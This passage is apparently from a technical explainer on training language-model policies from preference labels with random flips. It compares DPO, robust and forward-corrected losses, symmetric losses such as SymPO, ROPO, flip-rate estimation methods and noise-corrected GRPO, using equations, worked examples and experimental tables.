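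Flips make the error grow faster with the margin M. On a single pair, the standard error of the best estimate from clean labels grows as e^(M/2), the square root of the factor in the bound. With flips at a fixed rate, it grows as e^M, the full factor. This follows from the Fisher information, which falls as e^(−M) for clean labels and as e^(−2M) for flipped ones. For 10,000 labels on a pair with p = 0.99, the standard error is about 0.10 without flips and 0.39 at a flip rate of 10%. The lower bound doesn't reflect this effect because its hard cases can all be close to p = 1/2.

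A policy may still be good if its margins are inaccurate. At β = 0.1, an error in a large margin hardly changes which answers the policy gives, as with the margins that flips shrink under plain DPO. The error matters if a feature appears in the data only in lopsided comparisons and the policy later has to account for it in close ones.

The proofs treat these situations alike. They apply the smallest slope of σ over all allowed margins to every pair, including pairs near p = 1/2, where the slope is twenty-five times larger than at p = 0.99. Chowdhury and colleagues suggested in 2023 that self-concordance, a property of the logistic loss that limits how abruptly its curvature can change, might lead to a milder dependence. In 2025, Wu and colleagues still had an exponential factor in their upper bound but none in their lower bound, so it remains open how much the reward gap has to grow with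 the largest margin.

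## Which other losses tolerate random flips, and what do they guarantee?

The robust DPO (rDPO) loss has no lower bound, and the learner must supply the flip rate ε. The forward correction, which models the flips within the likelihood, has a lower bound but still needs ε. Symmetric losses don't need ε, but they recover only which answer is better, not by how much.

### Putting the flips inside the likelihood

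The forward correction trains on the exact likelihood of the flipped labels, which conservative DPO (cDPO) only approximates. The policy's implied probability of recording a label is

q(m) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m),

and the loss is −log q(m). On a pair with many labels, its minimum is at σ(m) = p, the clean probability.

Luo and colleagues trace this likelihood to a 1988 paper by John Copas on regression with contaminated binary data. Giorgio Patrini and colleagues named the correction in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, which also contains the matrix version of the unbiased loss. Christiano and colleagues also used a forward correction, with ε = 0.05, to allow for random answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses one with a separate flip rate for each pair.

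Chowdhury and colleagues object that the forward loss is biased, and its average value does differ from the DPO loss on clean labels. If the clean label has margin 1 and ε = 0.2, the DPO loss is 0.31, while the forward loss averages 0.56 over the possible flip. But the learner uses the loss only to choose a policy, and its minimum is in the right place. They make the same objection to cDPO, where it matters more because the minimum is also in the wrong place.

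On a single pair, the forward correction and rDPO even give identical margins, as long as the observed share of wins lies between ε and 1 − ε. They differ when pairs share parameters. A label's gradient under the forward correction is its rDPO gradient multiplied by

(1 − 2ε)²σ′(m) / (q(m)(1 − q(m))).

This factor is the same whichever answer the label favours, so the gradients on a pair still balance at p. At ε = 0.2, it falls from 0.36 at m = 0 to 0.31 at m = 1 and 0.015 at m = 5, so pairs on which the policy is confident have much less influence. This weighting is right if the model is correct, because flips hide most of the information in lopsided comparisons.

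In Luo and colleagues' simulations with random flips, the forward correction was only slightly more accurate than rDPO. At flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, its error was 21%, 29%, 40% and 63% of the length of the true parameter vector, compared with 22%, 30%, 44% and 67% for rDPO. Plain DPO's error ranged from 36% to 87%.

The forward correction also relies more than rDPO on the model being right. If no available policy can match p on every pair, flips can change which policy minimizes the forward-corrected loss, but not which one minimizes the rDPO loss, because the average rDPO loss equals the clean DPO loss for every fixed policy.

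### A lower limit, but not a convex loss

At ε = 0.2, the forward loss on one label stays between −log(1 − ε), about 0.22, and −log ε, about 1.61. It therefore cannot fall without limit as rDPO's loss can, but it still rewards memorizing flipped labels. If clean labels always favour the better answer and all margins are large, a policy that ranks every pair correctly has an average loss of 0.50, while one that has memorized the flipped labels has 0.22. This gap of 0.28 stays the same as the margins grow, whereas rDPO's gap is 3.3 at a margin of 10 and keeps growing.

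If an answer wins at least a fraction 1 − ε of its recorded comparisons, its best margin is still infinite. Training increases the margin slowly, though, because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows.

These limits make the loss nonconvex. It is concave where the recorded answer trails by more than ½ log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 0.69 at ε = 0.2. On a single pair, the average loss still has only one minimum because it is a convex function of q(m), which always rises with m. When pairs share parameters, there may be several minima, and training could stop at a poor one.

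Training with the forward correction can also stall. For a pair with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, if the policy wrongly favours the worse answer by a margin of 5, the average push towards the better answer is 0.73 under DPO, 0.89 under rDPO and 0.013 under the forward correction. This is probably a minor risk for language models, because preference training starts from the reference policy, where every margin is zero. Luo and colleagues started their forward-corrected fits from the DPO solution.

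### Losses that need no flip rate

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals the same constant K at every margin. Averaging such a loss over a possible flip gives

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε(K − ℓ(m)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

Flips multiply every policy's expected loss by the same positive number and add the same constant, so they don't change which policy has the lowest expected loss. The argument works for any set of policies and doesn't use the value of ε. Brendan van Rooyen and colleagues proved the result for classification in 2015.

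The logistic loss of DPO isn't symmetric: ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is 1.39 at m = 0 and 3.10 at m = 3. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, replace it with a symmetric loss and call the method SymPO. They consider three such losses:

- the sigmoid loss, σ(−m), which falls smoothly from 1 to 0;
- the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at m = −1 to 0 at m = 1 and is flat elsewhere;
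- the unhinged loss, 1 − m.

Of these, only the unhinged loss is convex, and it has no lower limit. Any non-constant convex loss with ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K has the same problem. If ℓ(m) is convex, so is ℓ(−m), which equals K − ℓ(m). That makes ℓ concave too, so it must be a straight line.

The sigmoid and unhinged losses are also limits of the corrections for a known flip rate. As the assumed rate ε approaches one half, the forward loss approaches the sigmoid loss and the rDPO loss approaches the unhinged loss, up to scaling and a constant. Using the sigmoid loss is therefore like using the forward correction with an assumed flip rate just below one half, whatever the real rate is.

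This suggests that symmetric losses exaggerate preferences, and they do. On a pair where y₁ wins a share q of many labels, the average loss is

(2q − 1)ℓ(m) + (1 − q)K.

For any q above one half, this is smallest where ℓ(m) is smallest. The best margin is infinite for the sigmoid loss and any value of at least 1 for the ramp loss, whether y₁ wins 51% of comparisons or 99%. These losses tolerate flips because their target depends only on which answer wins more often, which uniform flips do not change. They also discard the strength of the preference, even when the labels are clean.

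### From the right order to a better policy

Nishimori and colleagues prove that a learned reward that ranks answers in the right order is enough to improve on the reference policy. They call such a reward rank-preserving, meaning that it puts one answer above another whenever the true reward does. A policy improves on the reference if its expected true reward is higher.

The proof for DPO-style training is short. Let w(y) = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) be the factor by which training changes an answer's probability. Its average under the reference policy is 1, so

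E_π[r] − E_ref[r] = Cov_ref(r, w),

where r is the true reward and Cov_ref is the covariance when answers come from the reference policy. If w is larger for every answer with a higher reward, the covariance is positive and the expected reward rises.

The theorem assumes that most people prefer the answer with the higher reward, which is always true under the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that every pair of answers has some chance of appearing in the data, that the reference policy gives every answer some probability, and that at least two rewards differ. Under these assumptions, training on flipped labels gives the right order in the limit of unlimited labels. With finite data, finding the better answer when p = 0.6 takes nearly three times as many labels at a 20% flip rate as without flips.

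The assumption about pairs is the hardest to meet. In the earlier example with four answers, nobody compared A with B directly, but DPO on clean labels still put A first by adding up reward gaps along the chain of comparisons. Orderings don't add up the way reward gaps do, and the sigmoid loss is equally low for every policy that puts A far above D, B far above C and C far above D, so it doesn't determine the order of A and B. People never compare most pairs of possible answers to a prompt, and the theorem doesn't cover how a network generalizes to those pairs.

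Nishimori and colleagues state their ranking theorem for a wide class of losses, including DPO's. The proof requires a single reward function that minimizes the loss on every pair. With the sigmoid loss, a large enough multiple of the true reward gets arbitrarily close to that minimum. With the logistic loss that DPO uses, the true reward minimizes the loss on every pair when labels are clean, but in general no reward function does when labels are flipped. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a correct ranking from plain DPO, which put B above A after flips. A few comparisons of the missing pairs wouldn't have changed that ranking.

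### When errors depend on the slot

People may make more mistakes in favour of whichever answer is in a particular position. Let e₁ be the probability of a flip when the clean label favours the answer in slot 1, and e₂ the probability when it favours the answer in slot 2. Nishimori and colleagues argue that this noise is equivalent to uniform noise at the average rate

πe₁ + (1 − π)e₂,

where π is the share of clean labels that favour slot 1. Their proof swaps the two answers in randomly chosen records, along with the label. Swapping leaves the loss unchanged, and afterwards the average flip rate is the same for both slots.

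But this rate is an average over pairs, and the rate for a particular pair can differ if the slot carries information about the answers. Suppose GPT-4's answer is always in slot 1 and GPT-3.5's in slot 2, with e₁ = 0, e₂ = 0.4 and π = 0.5. The average rate is only 0.2, but on a pair where people prefer GPT-4's answer 40% of the time, that answer wins 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 64% of the recorded comparisons. A symmetric loss then ranks the worse answer first, no matter how many labels there are. The same happens on every pair where GPT-4's clean win probability is between 1/6 and 1/2. Swapping the slots in the records afterwards doesn't help, because the wrong label moves with the answer.

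The reduction to uniform noise is valid if developers randomize the slots *before* annotators see the answers. Each answer is then equally likely to appear in either slot, so the flip rate is (e₁ + e₂)/2 in both directions. Developers should therefore randomize during collection rather than rely on a symmetric loss to correct for order later.

Nishimori and colleagues give the real-world example of an annotator who prefers GPT-4's answers regardless of quality. In that case e₂ = 1, but their theorem requires e₂ to be below one half. No loss could recover the truth from such labels, because they contain no information about quality.

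### What the SymPO experiments measured

In a small test, Nishimori and colleagues trained image networks on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits. Each image's true reward was its digit, and the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model before any flips. They measured how often the trained network gave the larger digit the higher reward.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
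| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

The sigmoid and ramp losses clearly help here, but probably not for the reason in the theorem. All pairs of different digits come up about equally often, so with unlimited labels the logistic loss would also rank the digits correctly at any flip rate below one half. Its fall to 58.3% must come from the limited data, most likely because the network memorized flipped labels over 100 passes. The sigmoid and ramp losses give little or no weight to labels that strongly contradict the network, which makes memorizing them harder. The unhinged loss gives every label the same weight, and its results were much worse even without flips.

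They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for one pass over 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH) and UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answers against reference answers.

| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
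| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss leads DPO by 1.3 and 3.0 points without added flips, and by 2.5 and 5.2 points with 40% added flips. So roughly half of its advantage at 40% is present without added flips. This may be because the datasets already contain flips, or because the sigmoid loss suits these training settings better. The significance tests used ten rounds of generating answers, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

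The comparison with rDPO is also uncertain. The rDPO formula in the paper's appendix adds the loss on the reversed label instead of subtracting it, which would make rDPO equal to cDPO multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε). The appendix also prints cDPO with its two weights swapped. That must be a misprint, because at ε = 0 the printed formula would reverse every label, yet cDPO scored 84.3% on HH. The rDPO formula may be a misprint too, but the results don't show whether it is.

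### ROPO: a symmetric loss with some DPO left in

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, combines a partly symmetric loss with a filter that removes suspicious labels. They start from the observation that DPO gives the most weight to labels that contradict the policy, and that these are the labels most likely to be wrong. They reduce that weight, which leads to the loss

(4α/(1 + α)²) · [−log σ(m) + ασ(−m)].

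This loss is the DPO loss plus α times the sigmoid loss, all multiplied by a scaling factor. The main experiments use α = 14. At that value, a label that contradicts the policy by a margin of 5 has about a quarter of the weight it would have at the start of training, whereas under DPO it would have twice its starting weight.

The noise-tolerance theorem covers only the sigmoid part of the loss. For any flip rate below one half, the sigmoid loss is lowest when the implied probability is 1 for the answer that people prefer more often and 0 for the other. The full loss also includes some DPO to give softer preferences, partly to avoid overriding minority views. It isn't symmetric, so flips move its minimum. The table shows the best margin on a pair with many labels, with the assumed flip rate equal to the real one for rDPO and the forward correction.

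| Loss | p = 0.6, no flips | p = 0.6, ε = 0.2 | p = 0.9, no flips | p = 0.9, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.24 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| rDPO and forward correction | 0.41 | 0.41 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| ROPO loss, α = 14 | 2.04 | 1.48 | 4.79 | 3.32 |
| Ramp | 1 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more |
| Sigmoid | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

In these examples, flips shrink ROPO's margins by about 30%, less than they shrink DPO's. But every ROPO margin is well above the true reward gap. For nearly even pairs, the ROPO loss multiplies the implied probability's distance from one half by 1 + α/2, which is 8 here.

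The filter alternates with training. Liang and colleagues give each label a weight between 0 and 1, fix the sum of the weights, and minimize the weighted loss over both the policy and the weights. The best weights are always 1 for the labels with the lowest loss and 0 for the rest, so the method drops the 20% of labels with the highest loss and continues training. Neither step can raise the weighted loss, so the process converges, though not necessarily to the right labels.

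For each dropped pair, the method also generates three new answers. It pairs original answers with new ones, labels the original in each pair as better without checking that it is, and adds the pair with the lowest loss.

In one comparison, 60% of the labels that ROPO would drop were artificially flipped, compared with 34% for DPO. This difference must come from the trained models, because both losses fall steadily as the margin rises and so would pick out the same labels for any given model. The model trained with DPO had probably already learned more of the flipped labels. Liang and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the ROPO loss, which they say separates flipped labels from clean ones better.

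The filter can't distinguish a flipped label from an ordinary Bradley-Terry upset, and dropping upsets exaggerates preferences further. With p = 0.6 and ε = 0.2, the better answer wins 56% of recorded comparisons. If the filter drops 20% of the labels on that pair, all favoring the other answer, the better answer's share rises to 70%.

Liang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets and used GPT-4 as the judge. On summaries of Reddit posts, the Llama-2 model trained with ROPO beat the reference summaries 78.8% of the time without added flips and 79.2% with 40% flips. DPO's win rate fell from 56.8% to 35.2%, and rDPO's from 54.8% to 46.0%. Flip tolerance alone probably doesn't explain ROPO's 22-point lead over DPO without added flips, and the generated pairs may explain some of it.

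For the Mistral model on UltraFeedback at a 40% flip rate, DPO scored 82.7%, the new loss alone 86.3%, the loss with filtering 88.1%, and the loss with both filtering and generated pairs 87.7%. The loss contributes about twice as much as filtering in these figures, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. With 805 test prompts, each score has a standard error of more than one point, so the changes from filtering and from the generated pairs are too small to judge. Without added flips, the new loss alone did slightly worse than DPO (89.2% against 90.6%).

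Liang and colleagues report in the 2025 conference version that ROPO also beat every baseline they tested under four more realistic kinds of noise. Nishimori and colleagues tested the ROPO loss without the filter or the generated pairs. On UltraFeedback, it scored 62.9% without flips and 58.4% with 40% flips, a little below the sigmoid loss in both cases.

### Why order doesn't say how far to move

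Learned rewards can rank answers correctly and still produce a policy that is much too cautious or aggressive. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards 10, 9.9 and 0, and the reference policy gives them with probabilities 1%, 49.5% and 49.5%. With β = 1, the optimal policy almost never gives C, and its expected reward is 9.9. If the learned rewards are 2, 0.1 and 0, the order is right, but the resulting policy still gives C 44% of the time and has an expected reward of 5.5. This counts as an improvement under the theorem because the reference policy's expected reward is 5.0.

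Moving too far from the reference is the more likely problem with the sigmoid loss, because infinite margins minimize it. DPO is meant to maximize expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. Suppose two answers have rewards 1 and 0 and equal reference probabilities, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time and scores 0.62 on this objective. A policy that always gives the better answer has the highest possible reward but scores only 0.31, below the untrained reference's 0.50.

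In practice, the margins under a sigmoid loss depend on when training stops. If a single margin could move freely, 100 steps of size 1 along the average gradient would take it to 4.3 for p = 0.9 and 2.7 for p = 0.6. Stronger preferences get larger margins only because their margins grow faster. With a 20% flip rate, the same training would take the margins to 3.7 and 2.1, because flips multiply the average gradient by 1 − 2ε, which has the same effect as lowering the learning rate by that factor.

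With rDPO or the forward correction, β and the recovered reward gaps together determine how far the policy should move. With a symmetric loss, β does not serve this purpose, so a developer has to control the distance directly, for example by measuring the KL divergence during training and stopping at a chosen value.

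## What happens when the flip rate is unknown or set wrongly?

Robust DPO and the forward correction both need a value for the flip rate, and outside privacy applications nobody knows the true one. Suppose labels flip at rate ε but a developer sets the rate to e. On a pair with many labels, the rDPO loss then has its minimum at

σ(m) = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

Substituting q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p gives

σ(m) − 1/2 = ((1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2e)) · (p − 1/2).

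Setting the flip rate e wrongly multiplies every preference probability's distance from one half by the same factor, which is below 1 if e is too low and above 1 if e is too high.

In the running example, p = 0.9, ε = 0.2 and q = 0.74. Setting e = 0.1 gives a target of 0.8 and a margin of 1.39 instead of 2.20. Plain DPO would reach the same margin on labels with a flip rate of 12.5%, so setting e too low still corrects part of the damage. Setting e = 0.3 gives a target of 1.1, which no finite margin can meet, and the loss falls without limit. The target already reaches 1, which no finite margin can meet either, at e = 0.26, only six percentage points above the true rate.

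### Overestimates do more harm

When pairs share weights, close comparisons limit the margins of lopsided ones, but setting the flip rate too high still has a very different effect from setting it too low. In the earlier example of a policy with one feature, suppose half of the comparisons have a true margin of 1, and the other half have a feature difference four times as large and a true margin of 4. The true weight is 1, and ε is 0.2. The table shows what rDPO converges to with unlimited labels.

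| Assumed rate e | Target for the pair with p = 0.9 | Margin (true value 2.20) | Weight in the one-feature policy (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.49 |
| 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.23 | 0.94 | 2.83 | 2.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 | infinite |
| 0.30 | 1.10 | infinite | infinite |

Assuming a flip rate three points too low reduces the weight by 28%, while assuming one three points too high more than doubles it. The loss has no minimum when the assumed rate is about 24% or higher. The gradient's variance also grows with the assumed rate e, as 1/(1 − 2e)². A value toward the low end of the plausible range is therefore safer when a developer is unsure of ε.

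An overestimate does less harm with the other losses. On a single pair, the forward correction has the same best margin as rDPO, which is infinite at e = 0.3, but its gradient nearly vanishes as the margin grows. At a margin of 5, it pushes the margin up about 200 times more weakly than rDPO does. For conservative DPO, an overestimate only shrinks the margin further, to 0.39 at e = 0.3.

Any e below one half leaves the target on the correct side of one half, so the better answer still ranks first on pairs that people have compared many times. But rDPO can misrank answers that people compared only indirectly, through other answers. In the earlier example with four answers, where flips made plain DPO rank B above A, rDPO with e = 0.15 still ranks B first, and A returns to first place only when e reaches 0.17. Overestimating the flip rate can also reverse such rankings. If the rewards of A,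 B, C and D are 3, 4, 2 and 0 and people compare the same three pairs, then with e = 0.23 A's margin over D goes to infinity while B's settles at about 5, so A ranks above B despite its lower reward.

### Can the labels reveal the rate?

We can't separate ε from p using a single pair, but we can bound ε. Since q never exceeds 1 − ε, the flip rate is at most 1 − q, which is 26% in the running example.

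The limit becomes an estimate if the clean outcome is nearly certain. When everyone would prefer y₁, every recorded vote for y₂ is a flip, and the share of such votes is ε. Researchers who study noisy classification call such examples anchor points. Developers could make their own, for instance by pairing a good answer with an answer to a different question. At a flip rate of 10%, 900 labels on such pairs, each of which can come from a different pair, give a standard error of one percentage point.

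The estimate is slightly high if the pairs are less certain than assumed. If 2% of clean votes go to the worse answer, a flip rate of 10% is estimated as 11.6%. Choosing the pairs with the most lopsided recorded votes as anchors makes the estimate too low, because those pairs tend to have had few flips by chance. Anchors also measure carelessness only on obvious comparisons, which may differ from carelessness on hard ones. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a related method that infers how reliable users are without repeated labels, using an asymmetry between the two models that wrote the answers.

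Without anchors, the Bradley-Terry model still provides some information about ε. Clean log-odds add up. If three answers have rewards 0, 1 and 2, the log-odds are 1 for each neighbouring pair and 2 for the outer pair. Flips break this pattern because they shrink large gaps more than small ones. At ε = 0.1, the recorded log-odds are 0.78 for each neighbouring pair and 1.42 for the outer pair, less than the neighbouring pairs' sum of 1.55. Only a flip rate of 10% makes the corrected log-odds add up again.

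The signal is weak: the highest-reward answer wins 80.5% of recorded comparisons with the lowest, and would win 82.5% if the outer log-odds really were 1.55. Each of the three pairs would need about 3,300 labels before the discrepancy reached two standard errors. Estimating the flip rate with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 39,000 labels per pair.

The estimated flip rate also depends on the Bradley-Terry model being exactly right, because ordinary differences between annotators can affect it as much as flips do. Suppose no labels flip, but half of the annotators respond to reward gaps as if they were half as large, and the other half as if they were 1.5 times as large. The log-odds are then 0.94 for neighbouring pairs and 1.67 for the outer pair, a bigger discrepancy than 10% flips produce, and the estimated flip rate is 9%. If choices instead follow the probit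 model, a true rate of 10% is estimated as about 7%.

### What cross-validation selects

Chowdhury and colleagues tuned the rate on Anthropic's dialogue data by training rDPO with assumed rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and comparing accuracy on part of the test set. They chose 10%, the lowest rate they tried. But the held-out labels contain flips too, and what a developer can learn from them depends on the metric used to compare models.

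For the running example, the next table shows how policies trained with different values of e on unlimited labels score on new labels for the same pair.

| Assumed rate e | Accuracy, recorded labels | DPO loss, recorded labels | rDPO loss with rate e, recorded labels | Forward loss with rate e, recorded labels | DPO loss, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.406 |
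| 0.10 | 74% | 0.584 | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.362 |
| 0.20 | 74% | 0.677 | 0.325 | 0.573 | 0.325 |
| 0.25 | 74% | 1.032 | 0.098 | 0.573 | 0.409 |

Accuracy can't distinguish these policies, since they all favour the same answer. Accuracy on recorded labels equals ε plus (1 − 2ε) times the accuracy on clean labels, so it still ranks policies by how often they order pairs correctly. But it doesn't measure the size of the margins, which e controls. When accuracy does vary with e in a real experiment, the likely causes are memorized labels, early stopping and sampling error. The chosen rate is then a training setting that worked rather than an estimate of ε.

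The DPO loss on recorded labels is lowest for a policy that matches q, so choosing the flip rate by this loss results in no correction. The rDPO loss is a different function for each candidate rate, and higher rates give lower values, so choosing the rate with the lowest loss selects the highest candidate rate.

Only the forward loss is a sound criterion here, because it measures how well each combination of policy and flip rate predicts the recorded labels. On a single pair, the loss is the same for every rate below e = 0.26, since each has a margin that reproduces q. Across many pairs, the loss can differ between rates because log-odds are additive, but the differences are tiny. In the example with three answers, allowing for the true 10% flip rate lowers the average held-out loss by 0.0002, from about 0.58.

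Clean held-out labels solve the problem. The ordinary DPO loss on these labels is lowest at e = 0.2, and about 180 of them are enough to separate e = 0.2 from e = 0.1 by two standard errors on this pair. The clean-label column shows the asymmetry again, since overestimating the flip rate by five points does as much harm as ignoring the flips.

### Estimating the rate from a fitted reward

A model that scores answers can be used to estimate the flip rate ε even when each pair has only one label, because it combines evidence from thousands of pairs. As the model's predicted margin grows, the share of recorded labels that agree with its prediction should rise toward 1 − ε, so the level at which this share flattens gives the flip rate.

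Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, build an estimator of this kind. Experts compared pairs of crystals by how flat their electronic energy bands looked, and a neural network learned a reward from the comparisons. The network fits its training comparisons almost perfectly, so a flip rate estimated on them would be too low. Okabe and colleagues instead split the comparisons into five parts, train on four and estimate the flip rate ε on the fifth. They freeze the reward and compute a Bayesian posterior for ε, allowing for uncertainty in the scale that converts reward differences into log-odds. The prior for ε has a mean of 10%, and they replace the log-likelihood with a robust score so that a few very surprising labels don't dominate the estimate.

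They tested the estimator by reversing known shares of 2,714 labels derived from a numerical flatness score. They repeated the test with the kind of approximate margin that developers often use for diffusion models, whose exact probabilities take too much computation to calculate.

| Share of labels reversed | Estimate with the exact margin | Estimate with the approximate margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
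| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

With the exact margin, the 95% intervals contained the true rate in all three tests with reversed labels. The estimate of 27.8% for a true rate of 20% would still be a serious error for rDPO, because every pair with p above 0.87 would have no finite optimal margin. With the approximate margin, every estimate was about 20 points too high. Errors in the predicted margins make the model confidently wrong about some pairs, which looks the same as flipping.

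This was also an easier test than human preferences would be. The flatness score always picks the same winner from a given pair, so before the reversals the labels had none of the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model describes. On the experts' own 3,504 labels, the estimate was 5%, with an interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. The interval was computed as if the fitted reward were exact and the comparisons were independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

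Estimating the preferences and the flip rate together from the same labels leads to the same ambiguity as with a single pair. If a policy has already fitted the recorded labels, so that its implied probability is q, the flip rate that best explains those labels is zero. *RE-PO* alternates between estimating annotators' reliability and training the policy, and its convergence proof avoids this problem by taking the true preference probabilities as given. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each comparison has one true outcome, so it treats a win by the response with the lower Bradley-Terry score as an annotator error.

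Even with several labels per item, estimates of the flip rate can be far off. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) tests an estimator of random labelling noise for emotion labels, where a few people judge each text. In a simulation that matched the number of annotators and the patterns of disagreement in a real dataset, with about three labels per text, the average estimate was 37.5% when the true rate was 21.2%. The typical error fell below two percentage points only with 15 labels per text. Higher noise usually produced higher estimates, so such an estimator may be able to rank datasets by quality even when its estimates are too inaccurate to use in a loss.

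### Checking a small sample

A more direct method is to have careful annotators relabel a sample of pairs. But the share of recorded labels they contradict isn't ε, because two clean labels for the same pair can also differ.

A second careful label fixes this. Let D be the rate at which careful labels contradict recorded ones, and C the rate at which two independent careful labels contradict each other. Averaged over any mixture of pairs,

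D = ε + (1 − 2ε)C, so ε = (D − C)/(1 − 2C).

In the running example, D = 0.308 and C = 0.18, so the estimated flip rate is 0.128/0.64 = 0.2. The method needs neither anchors nor the Bradley-Terry model, but the careful annotators must never flip a label and must have the same tastes as the original annotators. If every pair were like this one, about 1,100 pairs with two careful labels each would give a standard error of two percentage points.

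Where each answer is simply right or wrong, C is zero and counting errors is enough. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, do this for reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Here the rewards come from a reward model that sometimes accepts wrong answers, at rate ρ₊, and sometimes rejects right ones, at rate ρ₋. If r is the recorded reward, 0 or 1, the corrected reward is

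(r − ρ₊)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

With equal rates, this is the corrected label from randomized response. For GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers. They then counted two reward models' mistakes on the 747 right and 747 wrong answers. One model had ρ₊ = 21.6% and ρ₋ = 32.4%, and the other had 2.0% and 39.2%. Altered answers may be easier or harder to spot than a policy's own mistakes, so ρ₊ could be different during training.

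They also work out the effect of wrong estimates. If the developer uses ρ̂₊ and ρ̂₋, the average corrected reward is the true reward multiplied by

(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ̂₊ − ρ̂₋),

plus a constant that disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. This is the same ratio as in rDPO, but with a milder effect. GRPO uses the reward directly, so the error changes only the size of the update relative to the KL penalty. rDPO turns the rescaled probability into log-odds, which go to infinity as the probability approaches 1. An estimate of 1 − 2ε that is 20% too low is enough to do this at p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2.

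With 747 answers of each kind, the theorem guarantees at 95% confidence that the estimate of 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ is within 23.5% of the true value for the first reward model and 18.4% for the second. These bounds are conservative, since ordinary standard errors put the likely error within about 10% and 6%, respectively.

With the second reward model, the correction raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%. These runs used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, so correcting with the same pair of rates for every prompt multiplies each reward's deviation from the group average by a constant, here 1.7. Dividing the weight of the KL penalty by 1.7 would have the same effect, apart from the overall step size, so the gain may come from a weaker penalty. In another test, with artificial errors at known rates of 10% and 20%, the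 corrected model reached 71.0%, while training without errors reached 65.7%. Removing noise can't explain why the corrected model did better than one trained without noise, but a change of scale or variation between runs could.

### Weighting labels instead of assuming a rate

Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), the method Luo and colleagues propose, has no flip rate. It gives label i a weight w between 0 and 1 and sets the probability of recording that label to

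wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m).

If every weight were 1 − ε, the method would be the same as the forward correction. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 1/2 gives the label no influence, and a weight of 0 treats the label as reversed.

Training starts from a plain DPO fit. Each label keeps a weight w of exactly 1 unless it contradicts the fitted policy by more than a chosen threshold, measured in robust standard deviations of the margins. Beyond that threshold, its weight falls. Training then alternates between fitting the policy to the weighted labels and updating the weights. A penalty on −log w keeps most weights at 1, but it levels off, so the method can fully reverse a strongly contradicted label for a finite penalty.

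It is hard to tell from a single label whether it was flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true margin m, and thought a flip as likely as not, would misjudge a share 1/(1 + e^|m|) of labels, which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Classifying all n labels correctly requires margins of order log n, or about 9 for 10,000 labels. Their guarantee for RW-DPO therefore covers the direction of the weight vector and the flips on pairs with large margins. It doesn't cover the scale of the preferences, because the scale is estimated from close pairs, where a flipped label looks like a genuine preference for the usually less preferred response. The guarantee also assumes that the initial DPO fit points in nearly the right direction, and it describes much smaller cuts than those in the experiments.

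Luo and colleagues simulated random flips of Bradley-Terry labels drawn from linear models. They used 10 or 50 Gaussian features, 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons, and true margins with a standard deviation of 1, 1.5 or 2.5, and ran each of the 12 combinations 100 times at each flip rate. The table repeats the errors given earlier and adds those for cDPO, RW-DPO and labels without flips, all as a share of the true parameter vector's length.

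| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.563 | 0.728 | 0.872 |
| cDPO | 0.239 | 0.443 | 0.612 | 0.756 | 0.884 |
| rDPO | 0.445 | 0.219 | 0.303 | 0.436 | 0.667 |
| Forward correction | 0.311 | 0.212 | 0.289 | 0.404 | 0.634 |
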